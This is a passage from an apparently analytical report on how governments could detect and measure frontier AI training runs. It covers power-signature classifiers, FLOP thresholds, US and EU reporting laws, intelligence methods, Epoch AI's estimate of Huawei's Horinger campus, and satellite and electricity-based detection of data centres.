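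*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. At 43%, the classifier would miss a disguised job more often than it caught one. The method doesn't slow the customer's work. A rival method that records detailed chip activity makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, a delay no provider could impose on its customers.

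A customer who controls the machines might falsify what the chips report. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the electric current to a single Nvidia H200 with a probe around its power cable. The probe took 10 million readings a second, and five seconds of data were enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The test covered 17 language models and 25 other programs, and the test models were not in the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen in inference. Gargiulo also tried four ways of making training look like inference, and some worked.

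Both tests require access to the chip or its cable, which a provider is more likely to have than an outsider. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* instead uses an external meter to search a whole data center's power draw for the swings that pretraining causes. The data center is simulated, however, so the method still needs a trial at a real one.

The categories of training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to separate as their computing patterns grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already makes the distinction less clear, so a provider would have to find out whether a model's answers were being used for further training or sent to users.

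### Measuring the size of a run

Once a provider has identified a run, it can estimate its total compute with the same hardware formula outsiders use. The provider knows the actual number of chips and hours, which removes most of the guesswork. But bills alone may not show whether a run crossed a legal threshold.

Suppose a customer uses 25,000 H100s for 90 days, or 54 million chip-hours:

- With 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilization, the total is about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP.
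- With 8-bit arithmetic at 45% utilization, it is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

A provider can't tell from the bill alone whether a training run used well under or well over 10^26 operations. To find out, it needs readings from the machines or has to rely on what the customer says.

Bills are also poor evidence of when a run starts. Large developers reserve clusters for years and pay for them whether or not they use them, so the bill may look the same before, during and after a run. Changes in network traffic and power use are much better evidence.

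### What the provider cannot see

A compute provider doesn't normally know what a customer's model can do. Heim and colleagues conclude that, without access to the customer's code and data, the provider also can't check whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They hope such checks will eventually be possible through confidential computing, in which secure hardware keeps a job private but can prove selected facts about it.

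Some proposed limits depend on this hidden information. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as the limit. A provider can't calculate pretraining loss from power use or network traffic, so a government enforcing such a limit would need the developer's own figures.

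A provider may also be unable to tell what a job is for, because a large experiment or a recommendation system can look like a frontier training run. The provider can ask the customer, but its technical data may be consistent with more than one answer.

If a developer split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally among three providers, each would record about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and none would see a run above the threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this kind of evasion to "structuring", in which a criminal splits a bank transaction to avoid an automatic report. They argue that providers would need to report in a standard form so that someone could add up the parts.

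How much a provider knows also depends on what it rents out. A cloud company that runs the machines for its customers can collect all the technical data in the table. A wholesale landlord, which leases a whole building to one tenant, may know only the rent, the power use and the tenant's name. If only TeraWulf, the landlord at Lake Mariner, had to report, its reports would give a good record of the site's electricity use but almost nothing about the computing jobs run there.

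Developers that own their chips and buildings, as Google and Meta do, have no outside provider. As Anthropic buys more of its own hardware, reports from cloud companies could omit some of its work too, unless the law also covers developers' internal computing.

### Who has to report?

The main American and European measures differ in whether they apply to the developer, the compute provider or both.

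| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Revoked January 2025 |
| Same order | Owners of large clusters, including providers | 10^20 operations per second at one site | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Providers | Foreign customers, and large training runs by them | Not final by January 2026 |
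| Commerce Department proposal, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | Runs above 10^26 FLOP, or clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Never final; based on the revoked order |
| EU AI Act | Developers | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers | 10^26 FLOP | Signed; takes effect January 2027 |
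| Gottheimer bill | Providers | Use by certain foreign entities | Introduced January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Providers, through export licenses | Foreign access to controlled chips | Passed the House January 2026 |
| Warner's Secure AI Act | Developers | Dangerous capabilities | Introduced July 2026 |
| Warner's data center bill | Data center operators | 25 megawatts | Introduced July 2026 |

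Every AI-specific reporting duty in the table that is now in force applies to developers. European data center operators also report their capacity and energy use, but not individual jobs.

### The American rules that lapsed

President Biden's order of October 2023 came closest to covering both developers and cluster owners. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of safety tests. Companies that acquired a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The cluster threshold, 10^20 operations per second, equals about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16-bit speed, so a single Abilene building would exceed it either way.

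The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would require American providers to verify who those customers were and to report, generally within 15 days, when one of them used the provider's computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have no similar duty for American customers, so Oracle could rent an entire campus to OpenAI and have nothing to report under it. Heim and colleagues pointed out this gap and recommended adding a similar duty for American customers.

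In September 2024 Commerce proposed requiring developers and cluster owners to notify the department each quarter about large training runs and clusters, including any they planned within the next six months. Of the measures in the table, this one best suited a government that wants early warning, because developers would have had to disclose runs before they began and providers would have had to disclose their clusters.

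President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. The customer-identity proposal could survive because it was also based on an order from Trump's first term, but Commerce still had not finished it a year later, when Congress took up the subject again.

The current administration prefers voluntary arrangements. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, developers may give the government a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Under this arrangement, the government learns about a model after its training run is over.

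### The laws in force

The EU AI Act's notification rule applies to the companies that develop models, which the Act calls "providers", not to cloud companies. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Because developers reserve computing well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a large run begins, so the notice could arrive before the model exists. However, the Act concerns models placed on the European market, so a developer might argue that it needn't report one it keeps for internal use.

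California's SB 53 has a higher threshold and gives less warning, because it doesn't require developers to say that a run is about to start. The threshold counts all the computing used in training, including reinforcement learning and later modifications. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish their safety rules and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

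New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. SB 53 has no such requirement.

### Bills in Congress

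Representative Josh Gottheimer's January 2026 bill would revive the customer-identity rule. It would give Commerce 180 days to write regulations requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Providers would have to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency about any customer linked to a "specified foreign entity", a category from tax law that includes companies controlled from China.

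The bill's title refers to foreign entities training AI models in American data centers, but its operative sections do not mention training, set a FLOP threshold or require providers to report runs. A provider would have to report a Chinese-controlled company that rented a few chips to host a website, but not an American developer's largest training run. The bill would help establish the fifth fact, the user, for a limited group of customers, but not the sixth or seventh. Commerce could bar a customer only after determining that the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity.

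The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap in export controls that lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department has warned providers that they may need a license if they know a customer is training a model for weapons or military intelligence. The Act would let the department control remote access more broadly. Depending on the department's rules, this could include arrangements such as ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips in Malaysia. A provider applying for a license would have to tell the government about the customer in advance, but the Act does not require regular reports on training runs.

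Senator Mark Warner introduced two more bills in July 2026, and King & Spalding thought them unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. The agency could offer advice but not block the release.

Warner's other bill covers any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it is used for AI. The operator would have to estimate its electricity use and describe its backup power at least 180 days before opening, and report every year afterward. The government would publish the results, and the bill would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented disclosure. Because 25 megawatts can power GB200 chips equivalent to roughly 22,000 to 25,000 H100s, the bill would cover much smaller sites than Abilene. The published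 results would not show what chips a site contained or what they were used for.

### Would a 10^26 threshold catch current models?

Anthropic's December 2026 statement that most of its models that year took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the American threshold is too high to catch many leading models. The estimates from earlier years point the same way:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
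|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 series, Nesov's revised guess | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Greenblatt's guess | 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

The last two figures are guesses. But unless the estimates are far off, a 10^26 threshold would have missed the first four models, while the European threshold would have included them all.

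California counts a developer as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic may still have to publish its safety rules. But developers must report on a new release only if that model is above the threshold. "Most" of Anthropic's 2026 models could therefore have come out without a mandatory report, though the company may publish reports anyway.

The threshold may also cover fewer capable models as training methods improve. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov considers a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods need only a third as much. A developer could then train an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. With slightly better methods, a model with the same capabilities would fall outside the law.

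A lower threshold would cover the models again but create more work for providers. At 30% utilization, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. Dozens of smaller cloud companies rent out chips, and any with a cluster that size might have to check for reportable jobs. But evasion would become harder, because a developer would need to split a 10^26 FLOP run among more than ten providers to keep each one's share below 10^25.

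The threshold also works differently depending on whether a provider must report what a customer could do or what the customer did. If it must report what a customer could do, OpenAI's use of Abilene would always be reportable, because the whole site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days at 30% utilization. The government would learn nothing new after the first report. Reporting what the customer did would be more informative, but the provider would need the kind of classifier that disguised jobs can defeat.

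Warner's Secure AI Act defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks and sets no FLOP threshold. But nobody can test those capabilities until the model exists, and a compute provider can't see them at all. A FLOP threshold is therefore still the more practical trigger for provider reports.

### The figures Anthropic chose to publish

Developers can also voluntarily disclose how they use their computing. In September 2026 Anthropic published three measures: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing. Wheatley quotes the company's aim of reducing the gap between what developers and the public know.

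The computing figures, 6% for safety work and 12% for AI-led research, cover one week in July. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed how a future agreement might use such shares, for example by reserving some computing for safety or limiting the amount available to AI research agents. The figures didn't include a limit on the company's total computing.

Neither share directly measures effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model. It also reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, more than twice its share of the computing in July. The two numbers measure different things in different months, so a government would have to know which one a developer was reporting.

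*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. That works out to more than $170 million a week for research and development. A 10^26 FLOP training run costing $270 million and spread over three months would use at most an eighth of that, so a developer could start or finish one without much changing the split between research and customers.

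These developer disclosures all come from Anthropic's own records. Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which supply much of its computing, had no part in them. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the measures, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff. The evaluators could check how the company classifies its computing jobs, which a provider can't do from a bill.

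## What can intelligence agencies add, and what would they still miss?

A government can demand reports only from companies subject to its laws. For a site in China, American and European officials depend on outside observation, and their intelligence agencies can collect evidence that open-source trackers cannot. It is hard to judge how much this helps, because the agencies seldom publish what they know about AI sites and almost never explain how they learned it. Most public knowledge of their methods comes from cases involving other targets, such as missile sites and telecommunications companies.

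### What agencies can collect

| Method | Facts it could add | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Classified imagery | Location, power, whether a building is running | Sharper pictures than companies sell, known from a weapons site |
| Interception and hacking | Owner, user, chips, job, size, dates | A reported break-in at Huawei, before the AI boom |
| Human sources | Any of the seven, depending on the person's job | A long history against governments and weapons programs |
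| Measuring heat, vibration and emissions | Whether a site is running, perhaps the kind of job | Use against weapons, vehicles and underground facilities |

Governments keep the quality of their satellite images secret. But in August 2019 President Trump posted a picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad that appeared to come from an American spy satellite, and independent analysts put its resolution at about 10 centimeters, three times as sharp as a good commercial image. At that resolution, an analyst could count even the small fans on a chiller, which would improve estimates of power, but would still not see the chips. Frequent images might help more than sharp ones, since an agency that photographed a site every day could tell to within a few days when the fans first turned.

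Interception can reveal facts that no image shows. In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The public doesn't know whether any agency has done the same to an AI data center. An agency with that access could read the billing and usage records that a compute provider would use to write a report, and so learn who ran which job and when.

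Monitoring a site's internet traffic is less promising. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the chips exchange results over the site's internal network, so data enters or leaves the site only occasionally, such as when training data is downloaded. Intercepting emails and calls between the people planning a run would probably reveal more, and could do so before the run began.

A human source is the other way to learn about plans. What a source can reveal depends on their job. An electrician may know a building's power and opening date, but only a few engineers and managers know which model will train there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists human, cyber and signals intelligence together as one of six possible ways to verify an AI agreement. It says the main advantage of intelligence is that a state may be able to gather it without anyone's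 cooperation, but calls its effectiveness unclear. Intelligence is also hard for third parties to check. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, other governments might have to take the US's word for it, because showing the evidence could expose the source.

Intelligence agencies call measuring physical traces MASINT, short for measurement and signature intelligence. ODNI's *MASINT* (2022), an introduction from the office that oversees the American agencies, describes sensors for heat, sound, vibration, radio emissions, and electric and magnetic fields. Its examples include submarines, missiles and the construction of underground facilities, but not data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that such sensors must be near the target, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

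In principle, a magnetic sensor beside a site's power lines might detect the swings in power that pretraining causes. An agency would then have a clue to the sixth fact, the job, without the utility's help. This is still conjecture. Operators also already have reasons of their own to smooth out those swings.

### What American officials have said about Chinese training

The most detailed official claim about a particular training run concerns the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules barred from China. The official added that the chips were probably together at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China.

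The claim covers four of the seven facts: a probable location, the chips, the user and the job. It leaves out the site's power, the size of the run and its dates. It also came too late to serve as an early warning, since the training was over and the model was about to be released. The official wouldn't say how the government knew.

Secret collection may not have been necessary, because the press had reported much of the story in December. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes The Information's report, based on unnamed sources, that companies installed the chips in data centers in other countries, let equipment makers inspect them, then took them apart and shipped them to China. The official's statement may have rested on intelligence, a customs investigation or sources like The Information's.

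In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided open-source evidence from the weights, or internal numbers, of models that Chinese companies had published. Developers start a new model with random weights, whose exact values depend partly on the hardware. Six models released since April, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still carried traces of starting values that matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper chips.

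This supports the official's claim without proving it, because a developer could create the starting values on one kind of chip and train on another. The official had also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips, and at least one sign seems to have survived. The method works only on published weights, so analysts can't use it on a run in progress.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In one example, the agencies say Moonshot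 took a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

These accusations concern where the companies got training data, which is not one of the seven facts. They are still relevant to the size of a run, because good data can substitute for computing. The agencies call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model behind that figure, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the standard formula, pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. If distillation makes such small runs more productive, a government that watches only for large runs will miss more of the important ones.

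The advisory is weaker evidence of what secret collection can do, because American AI companies can detect distillation in their own records, and some had done so before the government spoke. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, according to Just Security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of distillation by April. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, but this is harder to learn from a company's records, so it may reflect intelligence.

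The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or combined several campaigns into one. Either way, analysts can't rely on the list to date a training run.

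### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei makes and owns the chips at its Horinger campus, also in Inner Mongolia, and no provider report about the site reaches a Western government. Outsiders can still estimate the site's computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI did so from satellite images and chip sales.

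The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, which suggests that they don't contain powerful AI chips, so Epoch left them out of its estimate. Four buildings in the other two zones looked complete and had dense cooling equipment. Using its cooling model, Epoch estimated that these four have 286 megawatts of IT power in total.

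The published figure of 170 megawatts is lower for two reasons. Epoch assumes that the racks are only about 76% full, the rate reported for the wider district, and one of the four buildings had not started operating:

- 286 megawatts × about 76% ≈ 216 megawatts
- 216 − 46 megawatts for the building not yet running = 170 megawatts

To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the total 81,000 H100-equivalents.

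Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. On the central estimate, the site has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, with a range of about 3% to 12% across the interval. As a check, they calculate that Horinger would have used 11% of the 910C chips sold by March 2026, which seems plausible. But the sales figure is Epoch's own estimate, and Huawei's output is one of the least certain numbers in that data.

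The result depends heavily on two assumptions, the occupancy rate and the type of chip. The occupancy rate is an average for the district, and Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller. If every rack in the three working buildings were in use, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. The type of chip matters more, since the same 170 megawatts would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, well above Epoch's interval. Huawei has obvious reasons to use its own chips, and no public evidence connects Horinger with the Blackwells that the American official placed in the same region. An agency with access to delivery records could confirm the type of chip, which can't be done from images.

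Epoch AI dates the site's growth from seven sharp images and some local announcements:

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power in use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | 0 |
| June 2025 | Moving fans on the first building | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Moving fans and parked cars at the second | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Moving fans on the third | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Forecast for the fourth, from a local government notice | 216 MW |

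Chinese records can therefore be as useful as American permits. The fourth building completed an acceptance filing around September 23, according to the notice, and Epoch allowed three more months for installing the servers. Based on construction in the August images, Epoch also expects a fifth AI building in February 2028, which would bring the site to 351 megawatts.

The last three facts remain unknown. Epoch names Huawei as the owner of the chips but names no user, and Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a mixture of customers. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus contains servers designed for both training and inference, so we can't tell from the equipment which of the two it is doing. At 30% utilization and 8-bit speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 24 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. The images are months apart, so several such runs could start and finish between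 one image and the next.

Horinger is also one of the best-studied sites in China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, but doesn't identify most of them as AI sites. It notes that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant files no American-style annual report, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most original sources are in Chinese. ChinaTalk hoped that the US government keeps a credible secret estimate of China's computing power, but outsiders know little about whether one exists.

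### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of 10 megawatts or more, mainly with satellites, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. They equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months.

They attribute this to cooling. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt data center fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

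The direct evidence for the limit is a single computer program. Joshua Clymer published it in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. This is thin support for a number that a treaty might rely on:

- The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The program was never tried on anything between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so its real limit could be anywhere in that range.
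- Four is a very small sample. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.
- Recognizing known data centers is easier than searching a country. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on one analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. The explanation about cooling makes a limit near 10 megawatts plausible, but 10 is a round number in a poorly tested range.

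The amount of computing that fits under a detection limit in megawatts also depends on the chips. Ten megawatts supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Horinger's mixture of chips and about 12,400 with Abilene's. As chips improve, a site just too small to find will be able to train larger models.

All these figures describe sites that nobody was trying to hide. Concealment raises the size at which agencies can be confident of finding a site, but nobody has measured by how much. Evidence from other secret projects is mixed. The United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant near Qom in September 2009, before it began operating, and American officials said they had followed it for years. But American agencies failed to warn of India's nuclear tests in May 1998, although they were watching the test site with satellites. Intelligence agencies were watching Iran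 and India far more closely than they would watch the owner of an ordinary warehouse.

### Searching through electricity records

Investigators could also search electricity records. A data center uses a lot of power day and night, while most businesses use much less when they close. Investigators could ask utilities for a list of every customer with a large, steady load and compare it with known sites.

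A list of facilities above 10 megawatts would be long but manageable. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above that size, and thought this was probably too low. They seem to have been right, since the facilities that Everlyn and colleagues map in China average more than 20 megawatts. The list would also include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and bitcoin mines, 137 of which the US government has identified in the United States. Investigators could rule most of these out quickly.

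Like satellite detection, the method gets worse as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers above 1 megawatt, and the list would also include supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, a hidden site would have a load similar to those of millions of American businesses.

Electricity records are most useful when combined with images, because the two can fail for different reasons. A building that looks like a warehouse may use far more power than a warehouse would. Suppose each method misses 30% of sites of a given size. If the misses were unrelated, only 9% of those sites would escape both. Deliberate concealment would raise that share, because an owner who hides a site from one method would try to hide it from the other.

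Unlike satellite imaging, this method requires the utility's cooperation. A government can get that at home, but in a rival country it would have to intercept or steal the records, or negotiate for them as part of an agreement.

### American agencies and American companies

Most frontier training takes place in the United States, the home of the five developers with the most computing, and American law largely keeps intelligence agencies from collecting on American companies. Four rules matter most:

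- **The National Security Act of 1947** denies the CIA police powers, subpoena powers and any role in internal security.
- **The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA)** generally requires a court order to intercept communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. The government has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.
- **Section 702 of FISA**, added in 2008, allows collection without individual court orders, but only against foreigners abroad. It forbids targeting Americans anywhere or anyone known to be in the United States.
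- **Executive Order 12333**, first issued in 1981, bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about Americans' domestic activities. At home, agencies must also use the least intrusive methods feasible.

These rules protect companies as well as people. Under both FISA and the executive order, a corporation formed in the United States normally counts as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all qualify. Training a large model doesn't make any of them an agent of a foreign power, so an agency couldn't get a FISA order against one just to learn about its next training run.

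Inside the United States, the executive order lets agencies collect public information, and information that a company agrees to provide, under procedures approved by the attorney general. An agency could therefore study the same permits and commercial images as Epoch, but it would have few ways to get better evidence. The FBI can get a warrant if it has probable cause of a crime, but in most of the country it is legal to start a large training run without telling anyone.

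Civilian regulators have more freedom to look at a site from above than this suggests. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. The Court added that using equipment the public can't generally get, such as satellite technology, might require one. That concern is now weaker for commercial satellite images, which are easy to buy, but not for images from spy satellites.

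The law on thermal imaging is less settled. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that federal agents needed a warrant to aim a thermal camera at a home where they suspected marijuana was being grown. The agents had also used electricity bills, and both methods could help find a hidden data center. The ruling relied on the special privacy of the home, and the Court has usually given businesses less protection.

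Foreign customers of American data centers are a partial exception. If a Chinese company's engineers in China rented chips in Texas, agencies could in principle use Section 702 to collect their communications, as long as the purpose was foreign intelligence. In 2024 Congress expanded which companies the government can order to help with such collection, after courts had ruled that one company, reportedly a data center operator, didn't have to. The change could help agencies identify a foreign user, but it doesn't let them target OpenAI's use of Oracle's chips at Abilene.

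American agencies can't close the gap by asking an ally to spy for them, because Executive Order 12333 forbids them to ask others to do anything it forbids them to do themselves. That rule applies even though British law, for example, doesn't give OpenAI the protections of an American citizen. An ally could still collect information on its own initiative and share it, at some risk to its relations with Washington.

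## Can provider reports and outside observation check each other?

American intelligence agencies can do little to check what American companies tell the government about their computers, so much of the checking would have to rely on public evidence. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of mandatory provider reports with outside observation, because few such reports exist. The nearest substitute is to compare companies' announcements with images of the same sites.

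### What Khazna announced and what the images showed

Khazna announced its data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, as 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists report compares Khazna's announcements with eight images.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Image |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 14 and 15, 2024 | Work has begun, and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Outline of the site and a line of disturbed earth |
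| November 16, 2024 | | The line is the start of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| April 21, 2025 | Steel structures are complete, and the first phase is due in December 2026 | |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| August 22, 2025 | | Steel nearly complete, except at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

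The images support the October announcement and contradict the one in April. No image dates from April 21, but Khazna could hardly have finished the foundations and the steel in 18 days, and the later images show the foundation work continuing. The Federation's author suspects the company was either optimistic or trying to seem further along than it was.

Khazna may also have meant something else by "steel structures". A mandatory report could avoid this problem by defining each stage of construction. Epoch AI has had the same problem with "operational", which some companies use when a site begins drawing power and others when its computing clusters come online.

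### How many American projects are late?

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that nearly 40% of US data center projects due that year might miss their deadlines by more than three months. The estimate came from SynMax, the company behind the drone flights at Red Oak and Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes two of the sites, both in Texas and both for OpenAI. The Shackelford County project is planned to have ten buildings and 1.4 gigawatts, but images from early April showed six cleared plots and construction on only one. In Milam County, only one building of a 1.2-gigawatt project was going up. OpenAI, Oracle and the energy company SB Energy all said their projects were on schedule.

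The companies and SynMax may not have been talking about the same deadline. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the date for the whole Shackelford campus, but Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* says that the builder, Vantage, had promised only the first building by then. SynMax thought this building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, or at the end of 2027 if work went at the usual pace. The April images therefore didn't rule out Vantage meeting its deadline, though they showed it had almost no time to spare.

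The 40% figure is harder to check than the individual sites. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* applies it to "energy projects" but doesn't give the number of projects behind it. SynMax also says it relies purely on observation, without interviews or permits, while Tom's Hardware describes cross-checks against both. The Financial Times may have added those checks itself.

Other estimates of delays vary with which projects analysts count. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives its range in the title. The data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, and that projects totalling as much as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

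In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject Sightline's figures. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing database, and argue that Sightline mostly counted speculative projects that no careful analyst expected in 2026. One was a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, where satellite images show no work. They add that their own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months, though this stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

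A government that wants early warning should worry more about projects that run ahead of schedule. Based on the pace of construction, SynMax expects one building, CMH-02-2, to open in May 2027, more than seven months before the official date it lists, December 31, 2027.

Outside observers can use permit records to check a provider's promises before there is a building to photograph. In June 2026 Oracle told investors it would deliver a campus in New Mexico to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029, because the campus depends on a new gas pipeline. State officials had refused to let the pipeline cross state land in March, and federal regulators opened a full review in May.

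### When outside observers disagree

A provider's records could sometimes be used to check outside observers' estimates. Nebius, a cloud company, uses a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, whose first building has a planned capacity of 50 megawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded from images of the chillers that the first 25 megawatts were ready around October 2025, and estimated that the rest followed in January or February.

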